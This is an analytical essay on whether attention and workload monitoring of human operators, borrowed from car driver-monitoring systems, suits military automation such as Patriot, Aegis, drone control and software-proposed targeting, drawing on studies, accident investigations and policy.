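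### The 2026 Army study

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory write in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* that turning body signals into a reliable trigger is technically infeasible at present. They left this step out so that they could study what should happen after the trigger.

Their system used a model instead. The researchers had calculated the workload of all 192 possible combinations of tasks in a simple flight simulation, so the computer could look up the pilot's workload over the past ten seconds and the next five. The model would give two pilots with the same tasks the same score, even if one was exhausted.

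Twenty-four Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours did four tasks at once: putting out warning lights, retuning a radio when they heard their call sign, keeping a drifting circle on a target and holding the fuel in two tanks at the right level. When the workload score became too high, the system selected a task to automate, and when the score became too low, it selected one to return to the aviator. The automation was deliberately imperfect, with a target score of 80 percent on three of the tasks and 85 percent on the circle task.

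Each pilot flew four ten-minute sessions, one for each combination of two ways of handing over a task and two displays. In the voluntary sessions, the system suggested a change by colouring a switch, and the pilot decided whether to make it. In the forced sessions, the system made the change itself. The transparent display had a panel showing the estimated workload and the thresholds for switching, while the opaque display had only the switches.

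The clearest result favours voluntary handovers. The researchers froze the simulation at intervals and asked the pilots about the situation. The pilots scored as follows on questions that tested their understanding.

| | Opaque display | Transparent display |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary handover | 85 percent | 82 percent |
| Forced handover | 70 percent | 57 percent |

Some of this gain may come from the questions. One asked which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and a pilot who had flipped the switch would remember that more easily. Pilots also scored better on the radio task when the handover was voluntary.

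Pilots also looked at the automated fuel task less when they had handed it over voluntarily, spending 12 to 14 percent of their looking time on it, compared with 18 to 33 percent when the handover was forced. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as well-founded trust. It might equally be complacency, since the automation was designed to make mistakes that the pilots should notice. Data on how often the pilots caught these mistakes would help to decide between the two explanations, but the researchers do not report any. The pilots' answers to a trust questionnaire did not differ significantly between the conditions.

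The finding about displays is much less secure. The researchers had expected the transparent panel to reduce workload, but they conclude that it increased workload (p = 0.002 on a combination of ten measures). This is plausible because the panel gave busy pilots one more thing to read. However, the pilots rated their own workload at 61 out of 100 on average with either display.

The averages in the report also fit poorly with its conclusion. Only two of the ten measures differed significantly between the displays, and pilots appear to have done better on both with the panel. Their multitasking score averaged 0.62 and 0.64 in the two opaque conditions, and 0.76 and 0.83 in the transparent ones. Their scores on the warning lights were also slightly higher with the panel. The text says pilots did better without the panel on questions about what would happen next, but they averaged 21 and 36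 percent without it and 72 and 54 percent with it. The table may contain an error, or the researchers may have misread the direction of these results. Until they clear this up, the study is weak evidence that transparent displays raise workload.

Vogl and colleagues advise designers to use opaque displays and voluntary handovers by default, and to reserve forced handovers for emergencies. The advice on handovers has better support than the advice on displays. Its main weakness is that a voluntary system depends on the operator being able to respond, so it doesn't help a pilot who is unconscious or too busy to notice a coloured switch.

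### Four hours with little to do

Drone operators often have too little work. Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues studied this problem in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), with funding from the US Office of Naval Research. Participants spent four hours supervising a group of simulated drones that largely ran themselves. The system needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes.

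MIT News reports that each participant watched four drones and chose areas for them to search. The researchers classified participants' attention as directed at the task, divided between the task and something else, or distracted. On average, participants were distracted for almost half of the session, or nearly two hours. They became less able to keep their attention on the task as the session went on.

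The best performer was attentive most of the time. But the second-best scored only 1 percent lower despite being distracted for nearly a third of the session, about 80 minutes. This participant switched regularly between the task and other things, and paid enough attention when the automation needed help. The researchers suggest that some distraction may help people manage boredom and stay alert. Cummings told MIT News that the question is whether people can pay enough attention "at the right time".

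This is a problem for any monitor that adds up time spent looking away, because it would have flagged the second-best performer for 80 minutes of distraction that apparently did little harm. But one person's success does not show that regular breaks would help others, since this participant may have just been good at the task. The result also depends on how the work arrived. An operator can look away between events if the system announces each one, but the driver of a Level 2 car has to notice a failure unprompted.

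*Assessing the impact of low workload in supervisory control*, a thesis from the same laboratory, found that operators who directed more of their attention to the task performed better, especially at tracking targets. This is another reason to keep measuring attention. Operators also kept much busier than the mission required. Being busier helped them find and destroy targets but hindered the automation's tracking. A monitor that used activity as a measure of good supervision would have counted some of this interference in the operators' favor. Operators with video game experience were worse at destroying hostile targets.

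These results suggest that adaptive automation should give bored operators some of their work back. That work has to be useful, because the operators in the thesis had already found unhelpful ways to fill the time. It also has to leave them free to notice problems elsewhere.

### Supervising the operators

In many military control rooms, an officer oversees several operators and is supposed to notice when one of them is struggling. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan explain that this is difficult because most of the operators' work is mental, and the officer sees only people typing, pressing buttons and leaning towards their screens. The effects of the operators' decisions may appear hundreds of kilometres away. The officer also has to combine information from everyone in the team, and so is at greater risk of overload than any of them.

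They illustrate the problem with an incident in Australian airspace on 29 October 1998. Two Boeing 737s were due to cross paths at 37,000 feet. A controller and a supervisor noticed the conflict 90 minutes ahead and marked it for later action. Traffic then grew heavier, a third controller came to help, and all three overlooked the conflict. An alert came from one of the aircraft at the last minute, when the two were already closer than the rules allowed. The supervisor knew what to look for but did not notice that the controllers had failed to act.

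Eye trackers can show a supervisor where an operator looks, but not why. In *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026), operators of civilian robots watched recordings of their own gaze and explained why they had looked from one robot to another. An officer can review gaze recordings this way in a debriefing, but not during an operation.

A team's results may also fall for reasons unrelated to the operator. Suppose software flags possible vehicles in drone footage and an operator confirms them. In the first week there are 100 vehicles, of which the software flags 95 and the operator confirms 90. In the second week there are again 100, but because of haze the software flags only 76 and the operator confirms 72. The team's results have fallen by a fifth, yet the operator has confirmed about 95 percent of the flagged vehicles in both weeks. An officer who saw only the totals might send the operator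 for retraining when haze had caused the fall. To find the cause, the officer needs separate records of what the software flagged and what the operator confirmed.

Once the officer has found a problem, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan offer four remedies.

| Remedy | When it helps | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the operator | The operator has not noticed the drop in performance or is attending to the wrong thing | A warning may distract an overloaded operator further |
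| Move tasks to other team members | Work is unevenly divided, or a colleague is better at the task | It fails if everyone is busy or lacks the skill, and organising it burdens the supervisor |
| Add or remove people, or change the level of automation | The operator has far too much or too little to do | New people need equipment, training and time to understand the situation |
| Change the mission's goals or timetable | The team cannot meet the original plan | Many deadlines are fixed, and other units may depend on the result |

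Cars rely mainly on the first remedy. The controlled stop at the end of the escalation resembles the fourth, because the car suspends the journey. The military programmes concentrated on the third, by increasing or reducing automation. A warning is simple to issue and easy to reverse, so it suits a distracted operator, but it can make matters worse for an overloaded one. A monitor that detects poor performance without identifying the cause gives the supervisor no basis for choosing a remedy.

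A computer could also supervise the operators, and it could monitor all of them at once without the limits of human attention. But it would apply fixed rules, which may not fit a new situation, and it could not judge from a conversation how someone is likely to cope over the next few hours. Software might therefore be more useful for alerting the officer to an operator who needs checking on than for choosing the remedy.

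### What is in service in 2026

None of the research programmes above is evidence that an armed force routinely measures operators' attention or workload and adjusts the automation to match. In the most recent study, reported in November 2025, the Army's aviation researchers still used a model in place of body signals and tested it in a desktop simulation. They propose trying the ideas in more realistic simulators and then in a research Black Hawk helicopter.

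Armed forces do use related technology. Some fighter helmets track the pilot's head so that the pilot can aim sensors or weapons by looking at a target. This shows that head tracking can work in a cockpit, but the helmets are not designed to judge whether the pilot is attentive. The US Air Force has also used software that predicts fatigue from sleep and duty schedules. It can help a commander decide who should fly, but it cannot detect that a particular pilot is falling asleep.

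Another system in service protects pilots without measuring them. Since 2014, American F-16s have carried automatic ground collision avoidance, which compares the aircraft's flight path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls the aircraft level and pulls up. It works whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted. This approach depends on the machine reliably recognising the danger by itself, so it does not help when the operator's job is to catch the machine's errors.

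Camera-based monitoring of pilots is closer to use in civil aviation than in military aviation, mainly for training. Aerospace America reports that software from Seeing Machines, an Australian company that supplies driver monitoring for Cadillacs and mining trucks, has been running in a Qantas Boeing 787 simulator in Sydney since late 2019. Two cameras record where pilots look, how often they blink and their head position, so instructors can see how a pilot gathers information before making a decision. The company has licensed the technology to Collins Aerospace, which is to develop cameras for real cockpits. The magazine says military aircraft could get the technology "someday soon", but its use in an airliner simulator does not show that it works in a fighter.

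The eye-tracking evidence for drone control stations comes from small trials. Peters, Surana and Bertuccelli (2015), in *Eye-Tracking Metrics for Task-Based Supervisory Control*, had four people supervise four or eight simulated vehicles for ten minutes each, to find out how to improve the display. They got complete eye-tracking data from only two people. The other two squinted and leaned towards the screen because the text was too small. This was useful for improving the display, but such gaps in the data would be a serious fault in a system meant to monitor operators.

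In the two complete recordings, only 4 percent and 1 percent of the participants' gaze fell on the map of all the vehicles while they searched an image for a target. Monitoring software might have classified this as neglect of the other vehicles, although the participants were doing their assigned search. Two recordings are only an illustration, but they suggest that the software would need data on the operator's current task to determine where the operator should be looking.

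There is even less public evidence about air-defence stations, and armed forces have reasons to keep such equipment secret, so a monitor may be in use somewhere without any published account of it. Showing that a monitor works would still require comparing how many of the machine's errors operators catch with and without it, and that evidence is missing from these programmes.

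## Where car methods fail in military use

Without such trials, the case for using a car's monitoring methods in a military control station rests on analogy. Driver monitoring works, to the extent that it does, because driving meets five conditions. One person is responsible. That person has one scene to watch, the road around the car. The right response to trouble, looking up and then braking or steering, is known in advance. If the driver does nothing, the car can slow down and stop, which is usually safer than carrying on. Finally, a warning can help because there are often a few seconds between a lapse and a crash.

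The table tests these conditions against three military tasks.

| Condition | Air defence | One operator with several drones | Review of targets proposed by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | No, a crew shares the decision, often across several sites | Often | Sometimes, but analysts, lawyers and commanders may each see part of the case |
| One scene to watch | No, the crew combines radar tracks, identification signals and voice reports | No, the right place to look changes with the task | No, the evidence is spread over files |
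| Known right response | Only once someone knows whose aircraft it is | Usually for flying, less often for using weapons | No, the reviewer is there to work it out |
| Safe fallback | Not under attack | Often, because a drone can circle or fly home | Usually, because the strike can wait |
| Time to warn | Seconds to a few minutes | Minutes on the way, seconds during an attack | Often hours, unless the target is moving |

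Car methods are least suited to air defence, which is also where armed forces have the longest experience of people supervising automated weapons and where investigators have best documented the failures.

### Two Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a US Army system of radars, computers and launchers for shooting down aircraft and ballistic missiles. A person must approve each launch in its semi-automatic mode, but in its automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly and misidentification is much more likely. Hawley says the Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode. That changed after crews used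 it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists what went wrong. The computer's criteria were far too broad for Iraq because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The battery's crew sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault that the aircraft's crew didn't know about. The battery had no codes for a simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery.

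The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and according to FlightGlobal they were monitoring up to 50 tracks. They fired, and the missile killed both men in the Tornado. If the crew had waited, the aircraft's changing path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it.

After this, commanders wanted a second look before each launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. He didn't know, or had forgotten, that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. With no real missile to intercept, the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and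 killed the pilot.

Sources disagree about how much the crews decided. Cummings and colleagues write that units typically left Patriot in automatic mode and that problems in this mode are believed to have caused the shootdowns. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. Each account may be right about one of the aircraft. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew that shot down the Tornado had to decide whether to fire and launched the missile, so the crew seems to have approved the launch, although the ministry doesn't name the mode. Hawley describes the F/A-18 shootdown as an automatic launch that nobody intended. If this reading is correct, the Tornado was shot down even though a rule already required a person to approve every launch.

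### The Defense Science Board's findings

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success because the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It identified three shortfalls behind the shootdowns. The encrypted form of IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating rules, displays and software were suited to a heavy missile attack, but the war involved about 41,000 coalition flights and nine enemy missiles.

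The last finding shows the same base-rate problem that gives drivers false alerts. American Patriot units hit friendly aircraft in two of their 11 engagements in the war, or 18 percent, although two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is only about one in 20,000. A crew that approved every engagement without thinking would have been right nine times out of 11.

The board recommended more involvement and control by operators, which would require new software, displays and training. Hawley doubts that people can do what this requires. He calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation" in many respects, because people are so poor at sustained vigilance. The two positions still overlap, since Hawley also wants experienced crews who know when to distrust the system. They differ on how much a redesign can achieve if the Army keeps moving people on before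 they become proficient.

Both accounts also place the causes well before the night of the shooting. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of their skills for tracking aircraft had weakened. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) adds that earlier tests had revealed the computer's classification errors, but that operator training did not cover them. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. In Hawley's view, the operators largely did what the Army had trained them to do, and a monitor that compared their actions with their training would have found nothing wrong.

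### The Vincennes and the Navy's approach

Like Patriot, the US Navy's Aegis system tracks aircraft and missiles, helps to identify them, and can fire with or without a person's approval. Kahn and colleagues contrast how the Army and Navy use the two systems. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. On Aegis ships, several sailors work to identify each tracked object and can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode.

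On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that Iran's air force also used. A sailor picked up a military IFF (identification friend or foe) code and reported an F-14 fighter. He had left the IFF query aimed at the airfield, so the code may have come from another aircraft there. The airliner didn't answer radio warnings and kept flying towards the ship.

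The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) includes an endorsement by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who found one mistake especially puzzling. A sailor reported that the airliner was descending when it was climbing, even though the ship's sensors had recorded the climb correctly. Three others in the control room also believed it was descending, though perhaps not independently. The captain had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire after he learned of the aircraft, and he gave the order 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

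The chairman concluded that the captain had acted prudently and that Iran bore the main responsibility. His verdict deserves some caution because he was a senior officer judging his own forces. He did recommend work on the displays, including a way to show on the large screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The investigators suggested that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*.

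Kahn and colleagues treat the case as the reverse of Patriot, with people overriding a machine that was right. They say that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, but the chairman wrote that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could identify an aircraft's type, and that this remained a matter for human judgement. On his account, the crew misread correct data rather than rejecting a correct answer.

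The comparison between the services is suggestive but rests on very few incidents. Part of the evidence for the Navy's scepticism is a training manual from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so it can't show how the Vincennes crew had learned to treat Aegis. The manual warns that IFF may malfunction. But it also tells sailors they must assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply comes, and a Patriot crew following that advice would have fired on the Tornado.

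A more recent case also suggests that keeping people in charge is not enough. Shortly before midnight on 21 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. One hit its target, whose crew ejected. The other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship's IFF had been failing for weeks and that the data link connecting ships and aircraft had been down for three hours that evening. The ship's crew believed both were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed. Investigators found that the captain had low situation awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. They judged his decision to fire neither reasonable nor prudent, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*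 (2025).

### Whether a gaze monitor would have helped

Nobody recorded the operators' gaze in any of these cases, so the last column of the table is a reconstruction based on accounts of what the operators were doing.

| Case | What the operators were doing | Would a gaze monitor have raised an alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Watching for missiles, querying the track, deciding within a minute | Almost certainly not |
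| F/A-18, 2003 | Responding to a false missile track, with a misunderstanding about what an order would do | Probably not |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Following the aircraft during a gun battle and misreporting its altitude | Probably not |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Relying on equipment that had been failing, with some distraction among the crew | Perhaps for a distracted sailor, but not for the false belief |

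These operators resemble the Volvo drivers who watched the obstacle and hit it. They were paying attention to the threat but misidentified it or misjudged what the machine would do.

A more advanced monitor might check whether anyone had looked at the information that contradicted the crew's belief, which on the Vincennes was the change in altitude, but its designers would have had to know in advance which number would matter. Even then, it could have missed the error, because the sailor who reported a descent may well have looked at the right number and misread it. If a computer can detect that altitude is decisive and rising, it can tell the crew that the aircraft is climbing instead of checking where they looked.

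### Fifteen seconds to veto

Cummings and colleagues report that in automatic mode a Patriot operator has roughly 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision. If the operator looked away as that period began, and the station used the slowest timetable that UN Regulation 171 allows for cars, the first warning would come after five seconds. That would leave ten seconds to look back, work out whose aircraft it is and cancel the launch. The most urgent warning would come after 13 seconds, leaving two. A car would begin its controlled stop after 18 seconds, three seconds after the operator's time to reject the decision had run out.

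Designers could shorten the timetable, but a one-second limit would produce constant alarms, because air defence crews have good reasons to look away from a track, such as checking another screen. The firing sequence is a better trigger than gaze, because the computer can sound an alarm every time it is about to fire, whether or not the operator is looking. A monitor could be more useful in the hours before, by detecting that someone has fallen asleep.

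Even an operator who was watching from the start would have little time. In a Level 3 car, the driver gets at least ten seconds to resume a task practised every day. The Patriot operator has fifteen seconds to identify an aircraft that may be out of radio contact. Cummings and colleagues consider this too short to deal with false targets or questions of identity.

### No safe stop under attack

When a driver ignores every warning, the car slows down and later locks the driver out of the feature. An air defence battery that did the same during a missile attack would leave the people it protects undefended. An attack is also when an operator is most likely to look overloaded, which could trigger this response.

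In 2003 the Army's Patriot batteries were subject to two rough equivalents of the car's last resort. Putting the launchers on standby was like a controlled stop, and the F/A-18 was shot down as they came back from standby. The US Air Force then barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence, which was effectively a lockout. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such approval, so in Hawley's view the decision took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that needed intercepting, so the lockout's effect on missile defence was never tested.

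A second operator is one possible replacement, but only if the two operators make their mistakes independently. Suppose each catches 70 percent of the machine's errors. If their misses are unrelated, only 9 percent of errors get past both (0.3 × 0.3). But suppose a fifth of the errors would deceive anyone who saw the display, and each operator catches 87.5 percent of the rest. Each still catches 70 percent overall, but together they miss 21 percent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125²). On the Vincennes, several people in the same room shared the false belief about altitude. The Navy's summary of the Gettysburg case, reproduced by SeaWaves, cites a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. A second operator therefore needs a separate source of information, such as a working link to the carrier, and enough standing to contradict the captain.

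Relieving a tired operator is a better answer to fatigue. This works between attacks but not during a one-minute decision, because the replacement needs several minutes or more to understand the situation.

The system could also return to management by consent when monitoring suggests that the operator may not be supervising properly. This prevents the machine from firing while nobody is watching, but leaves the battery defenceless if the operator is unresponsive. Requiring consent also limits how many missiles the battery can engage. If 12 missiles arrive within a minute and a person needs 15 seconds to approve each launch, the battery can engage only four. Hawley accepts that such saturation attacks require a high degree of automation, and warns that crews who distrust the system too much can fail as well.

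Requiring consent for only some kinds of target would be more practical than switching the whole system. A crew might let the computer fire automatically at tracks that only a ballistic missile could produce, but require approval for anything that could be an aircraft. This could still fail if the system misclassifies a track, as it did on 2 April, when interference produced a false track that it classified as a ballistic missile.

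### Several drones at once

A person who controls eight drones and looks at each in turn for five seconds leaves every drone unwatched for 35 seconds at a time. Under a rule like the car's five-second limit, six of them would count as neglected at any moment. The eye-tracking trial by Peters and colleagues suggested that a monitoring system would need information about the operator's current task.

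Drones have a better fallback than air defence systems. Many drones fly home or circle automatically when they lose their radio link, and a monitor could start the same routine if the operator stopped responding. On a quiet flight over friendly territory, this is close to a car's controlled stop. Over defended territory, a circling drone is an easy target, and soldiers who depend on its video lose their view at once. During an attack, the routine may be able to break off safely before the drone releases its weapon, but it can do little about a weapon already in flight.

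### Reviewing targets that software proposes

Target-review software sorts intelligence and proposes people or places to strike, and a person then approves or rejects each proposal. Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (+972 Magazine and Local Call, April 2024) reported on such a system in the war in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham the army had used software called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was a man. According to the article, the army knew the software was wrong in about one case in ten.

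The Israeli military denied this account. It said it did not use artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that its software was a tool for analysts, and that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot check which account is true because the sources are anonymous and the military has not published its review records.

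The dispute shows how much timing data could establish. If the records contained thousands of approvals made after 20 seconds, it would be hard to believe that each case had been examined independently, unless the analysts had done that work beforehand. Longer times would prove much less, since a reviewer can keep a file open without questioning it. A gaze monitor would have the same problem, because a reviewer who looks attentively at a photograph for 20 seconds to confirm that it shows a man appears fully engaged.

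The errors a reviewer catches depend on what they check for. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, and ten of those 100 name women. A reviewer who checks only whether a proposal names a woman catches those ten and approves the other 90 wrong proposals, however closely they look. A log of the documents each reviewer opened would be more informative than gaze data, though it still wouldn't show how they weighed the evidence.

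The usual solution is to measure the catch rate directly, but this requires someone to find out which proposals were wrong. After a road test, the testers know whether the car left its lane. After a strike, investigators may be unable to reach the site or identify the dead, and whether a person was a lawful target may depend on secret or disputed intelligence. A rejected target may not be investigated further, so a wrong rejection leaves even less evidence than a wrong approval. An army that investigated only strikes that drew complaints would also undercount its errors wherever nobody was left to complain.

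It can still test reviewers on a mix of invented cases and old cases whose facts are well established. This would show whether they notice a mistaken identity or an outdated address. The test would overstate how well they do if the well-established cases were also the easy ones.

### Helmets, darkness and secrecy

Even where a gaze monitor would be useful, it has to work in conditions that cars rarely face. Visors, gas masks and night-vision goggles can hide the eyes from a camera. Helicopters and tracked vehicles shake both the camera and the operator's head. A dark control room is less of a problem, because the camera's near-infrared lamps can light the face. But in a cockpit or an open vehicle, the same lamps could give away the crew's position, since many night-vision devices detect near-infrared light.

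Operators in a control room also get much of their information by ear. An operator who stares at nothing while listening to a pilot's radio call may be doing the most important work in the room. On the Vincennes, sailors passed the decisive errors to one another by voice, and a camera aimed at one sailor's face could not have tracked them.

Combat can also make body signals a poor measure of overload. The Vincennes was in a gun battle and at one point heeled sharply in a turn at 30 knots, so heart rates were presumably high throughout the control room, among people who were coping as well as those who were not. A detector calibrated in a quiet laboratory might have classified the whole crew as overloaded. If adaptive automation had then given the computer more control, it would have changed how the ship fought at a moment when everyone needed to know what the system was doing.

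Monitoring records could also be a security risk. A file showing which crews are exhausted, or that attention in a battery usually drops before dawn, would help an enemy choose when to attack. European rules keep a car's distraction data in a closed loop to protect the driver's privacy. Armed forces have this additional reason to keep such data local and delete it early, but doing so conflicts with the need to collect results from many crews to find out whether monitoring works.

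Seeding false targets in live operations is the most dangerous method to borrow. The track that led to the F/A-18's destruction was in effect an unplanned seeded target, because it looked real but nothing was there. The missile fired at it hit the aircraft instead. Airports can project a fictional gun into an X-ray image because the bag stays where it is while the screener checks. A fictional missile could lead a crew to launch a real one or distract them from a real attack, and crews who came to expect false targets might hesitate over a real threat.

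### What carries over

Fatigue detection transfers best, since a sleeping operator is a problem in every setting. The general who asked for a human-factors study of the Patriot shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A camera would help little during the panic, but during the long wait before it, a measure such as PERCLOS could prompt a supervisor to call for relief. This use meets the conditions that make monitoring work in cars fairly well, because closed eyes mean the same thing for everyone and there is usually time to act.

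Exercises and simulators are the military equivalent of closed-track tests, since crews can safely face false targets there. After 2003, the Defense Science Board recommended training with confusing scenarios that included "unbriefed surprises". Hawley reports that the Army added scenarios like the shootdowns and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. As of 2017, however, similar errors still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script. Such tests measure crew and machine together and come closer to measuring a catch rate than any recording of gaze does.

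Tests of whether crews catch the computer's errors need many cases. To be 95 percent confident that a crew would fire on fewer than one in 100 friendly aircraft that the computer had classified as hostile, examiners would have to present about 298 such aircraft and see the crew fire on none of them (0.99²⁹⁸ ≈ 0.05). A crew that met so many in training would come to expect them, so an army would have to pool results across crews and spread the cases over months, among many genuine threats.

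Gaze recordings could help reviewers after an incident. The Vincennes investigators established from the ship's data that the aircraft was climbing, but they never satisfactorily explained why sailors believed it was descending. A recording of where those sailors had looked might have shown whether they had misread the altitude, confused two tracks or repeated what a colleague said. Reviewers would have to guard against hindsight. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F/A-18 case because there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight, but Hawley objects that this was clear only to people who already knew the outcome. Crews who expect their gaze records to be used against them may also learn to look at the right places just to be recorded doing so.

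### What military policy requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets American policy on autonomous weapons. Its January 2023 version, which the Pentagon may have amended since, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, training, and controls that a trained operator can readily understand. Senior officials must approve some new autonomous weapons. Systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or saturation attacks under an operator's supervision are exempt from that review, and Patriot and Aegis do this kind of work.

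The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry's November 2024 directive, JSP 936, turns the policy's principles into procedures for developing, testing and using AI. NATO's 2021 principles of responsible use include appropriate interaction between people and machines and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

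All three require some human judgement or involvement, and the American and British rules also require testing and training. None of them sets a minimum share of machine errors that operators must catch, or requires armed forces to monitor operators' attention during service. Realistic testing could include measuring how many errors a crew catches, but a programme could also comply by showing that the crew can intervene, without measuring how often it does.

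An older American rule required air defence systems to remain under "positive human control". According to Hawley, nobody clearly defined the term, and in his experience officials considered the requirement met if there was "a warm body" at the control station, which is equivalent to monitoring a driver with only a seat sensor.

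## Whether operator monitoring belongs in system design

A seat sensor is enough to confirm that somebody is at the controls. The argument for measuring more than that has five premises.

1. The system is safe only if the operator catches some of the machine's errors.
2. Operators differ in how well they do this, and each of them does it worse at some times than at others.
3. A sensor or a test can detect a fall in performance before it causes harm.
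4. The system or another person can then do something useful about it.
5. The benefit is greater than the cost in money, annoyance, privacy and misplaced blame.

The argument needs all five. Proof that people get tired does not justify a camera if the camera detects tiredness too late, or if nobody can relieve the operator.

The NTSB makes the fullest case for monitoring in cars. It argues that partial automation turns the driver into an "automation monitor", and that decades of research show people are "poorly suited" to this work. It therefore wants driver monitoring in every new Level 2 car. But it warns that monitoring does not automatically keep drivers engaged, and it calls automation that promotes engagement by design "a stronger approach" than instructions and warnings. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, her statement as chair at the agency's meeting on its BlueCruise report,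 Homendy said she uses adaptive cruise control in her own car but avoids lane centring because "I will get distracted".

IIHS takes a similar position, since its ratings reward both driver monitoring and shared steering. Kahn and colleagues agree only in part. They call for ways to monitor drivers alongside better technical design, but their three recommendations concern users' qualifications, consistent design and organisations' policies. They also note that even airline pilots, who are highly trained and actively monitored, rely too much on automation when its interface is poor.

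### Whether safety depends on the operator

Manufacturers sometimes build the operator into their safety calculations without checking how operators behave. Kahn and colleagues describe MCAS, software that Boeing added to the 737 MAX to help prevent stalls. When Boeing rated how hazardous an unintended activation would be, it assumed that pilots would respond in a certain way. Investigators examined two crashes, which killed 346 people, and a third flight that narrowly avoided crashing. The pilots' responses on all three flights differed from what Boeing had assumed.

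An eye tracker would probably not have helped these pilots much, because they knew that something was wrong. Before the aircraft entered service, Boeing needed to find out how ordinary pilots would respond, and simulator tests could have shown this. So even where safety depends on the operator, testing operators' responses during development may be more useful than monitoring them in service.

Companies can also undermine the driver attention they depend on. The Altoona Mirror (2026) reports that Homendy showed a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat closes her eyes and pretends to conduct a symphony while talking to her children. Ford's engineers were relying on the driver to notice stationary vehicles that the car might not brake for, so a monitor in such a car has to counteract the manufacturer's own advertising.

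### Redesigning the task

If people are bad at watching automation, designers could give them a more active role. With cooperative steering, for example, the driver can adjust the car's position within the lane without switching the automation off. Engineers achieve this partly by reducing the force at which the system gives way to the driver. The car then holds the lane less precisely, and according to research that the NTSB cites, drivers notice this and rely on the automation less. Slightly less precise steering may therefore make the car safer overall than near-perfect steering would.

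IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes an online survey of 1,260 regular users of partial automation. Ford's and Nissan's systems allowed cooperative steering, while General Motors' and Tesla's stopped steering when the driver intervened. Participants watched videos filmed from the driver's point of view and said what they would do.

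| Scene | Would steer to one side of the lane | Would keep their hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 36 percent more likely with cooperative steering | About the same |
| Passing a pickup and trailer whose tyres touch the lane line | 26 percent more likely | 40 percent less likely |
| Passing the same pickup after it has weaved in and out of its lane | 29 percent more likely | 48 percent less likely |

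Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that drivers hesitate to intervene when they know they will have to switch the system on again. This is plausible and would explain why the differences appeared even though most owners believed, rightly or wrongly, that their system was cooperative. Each group included one hands-free system and one that required hands on the wheel, so hands-free operation is unlikely to explain the result.

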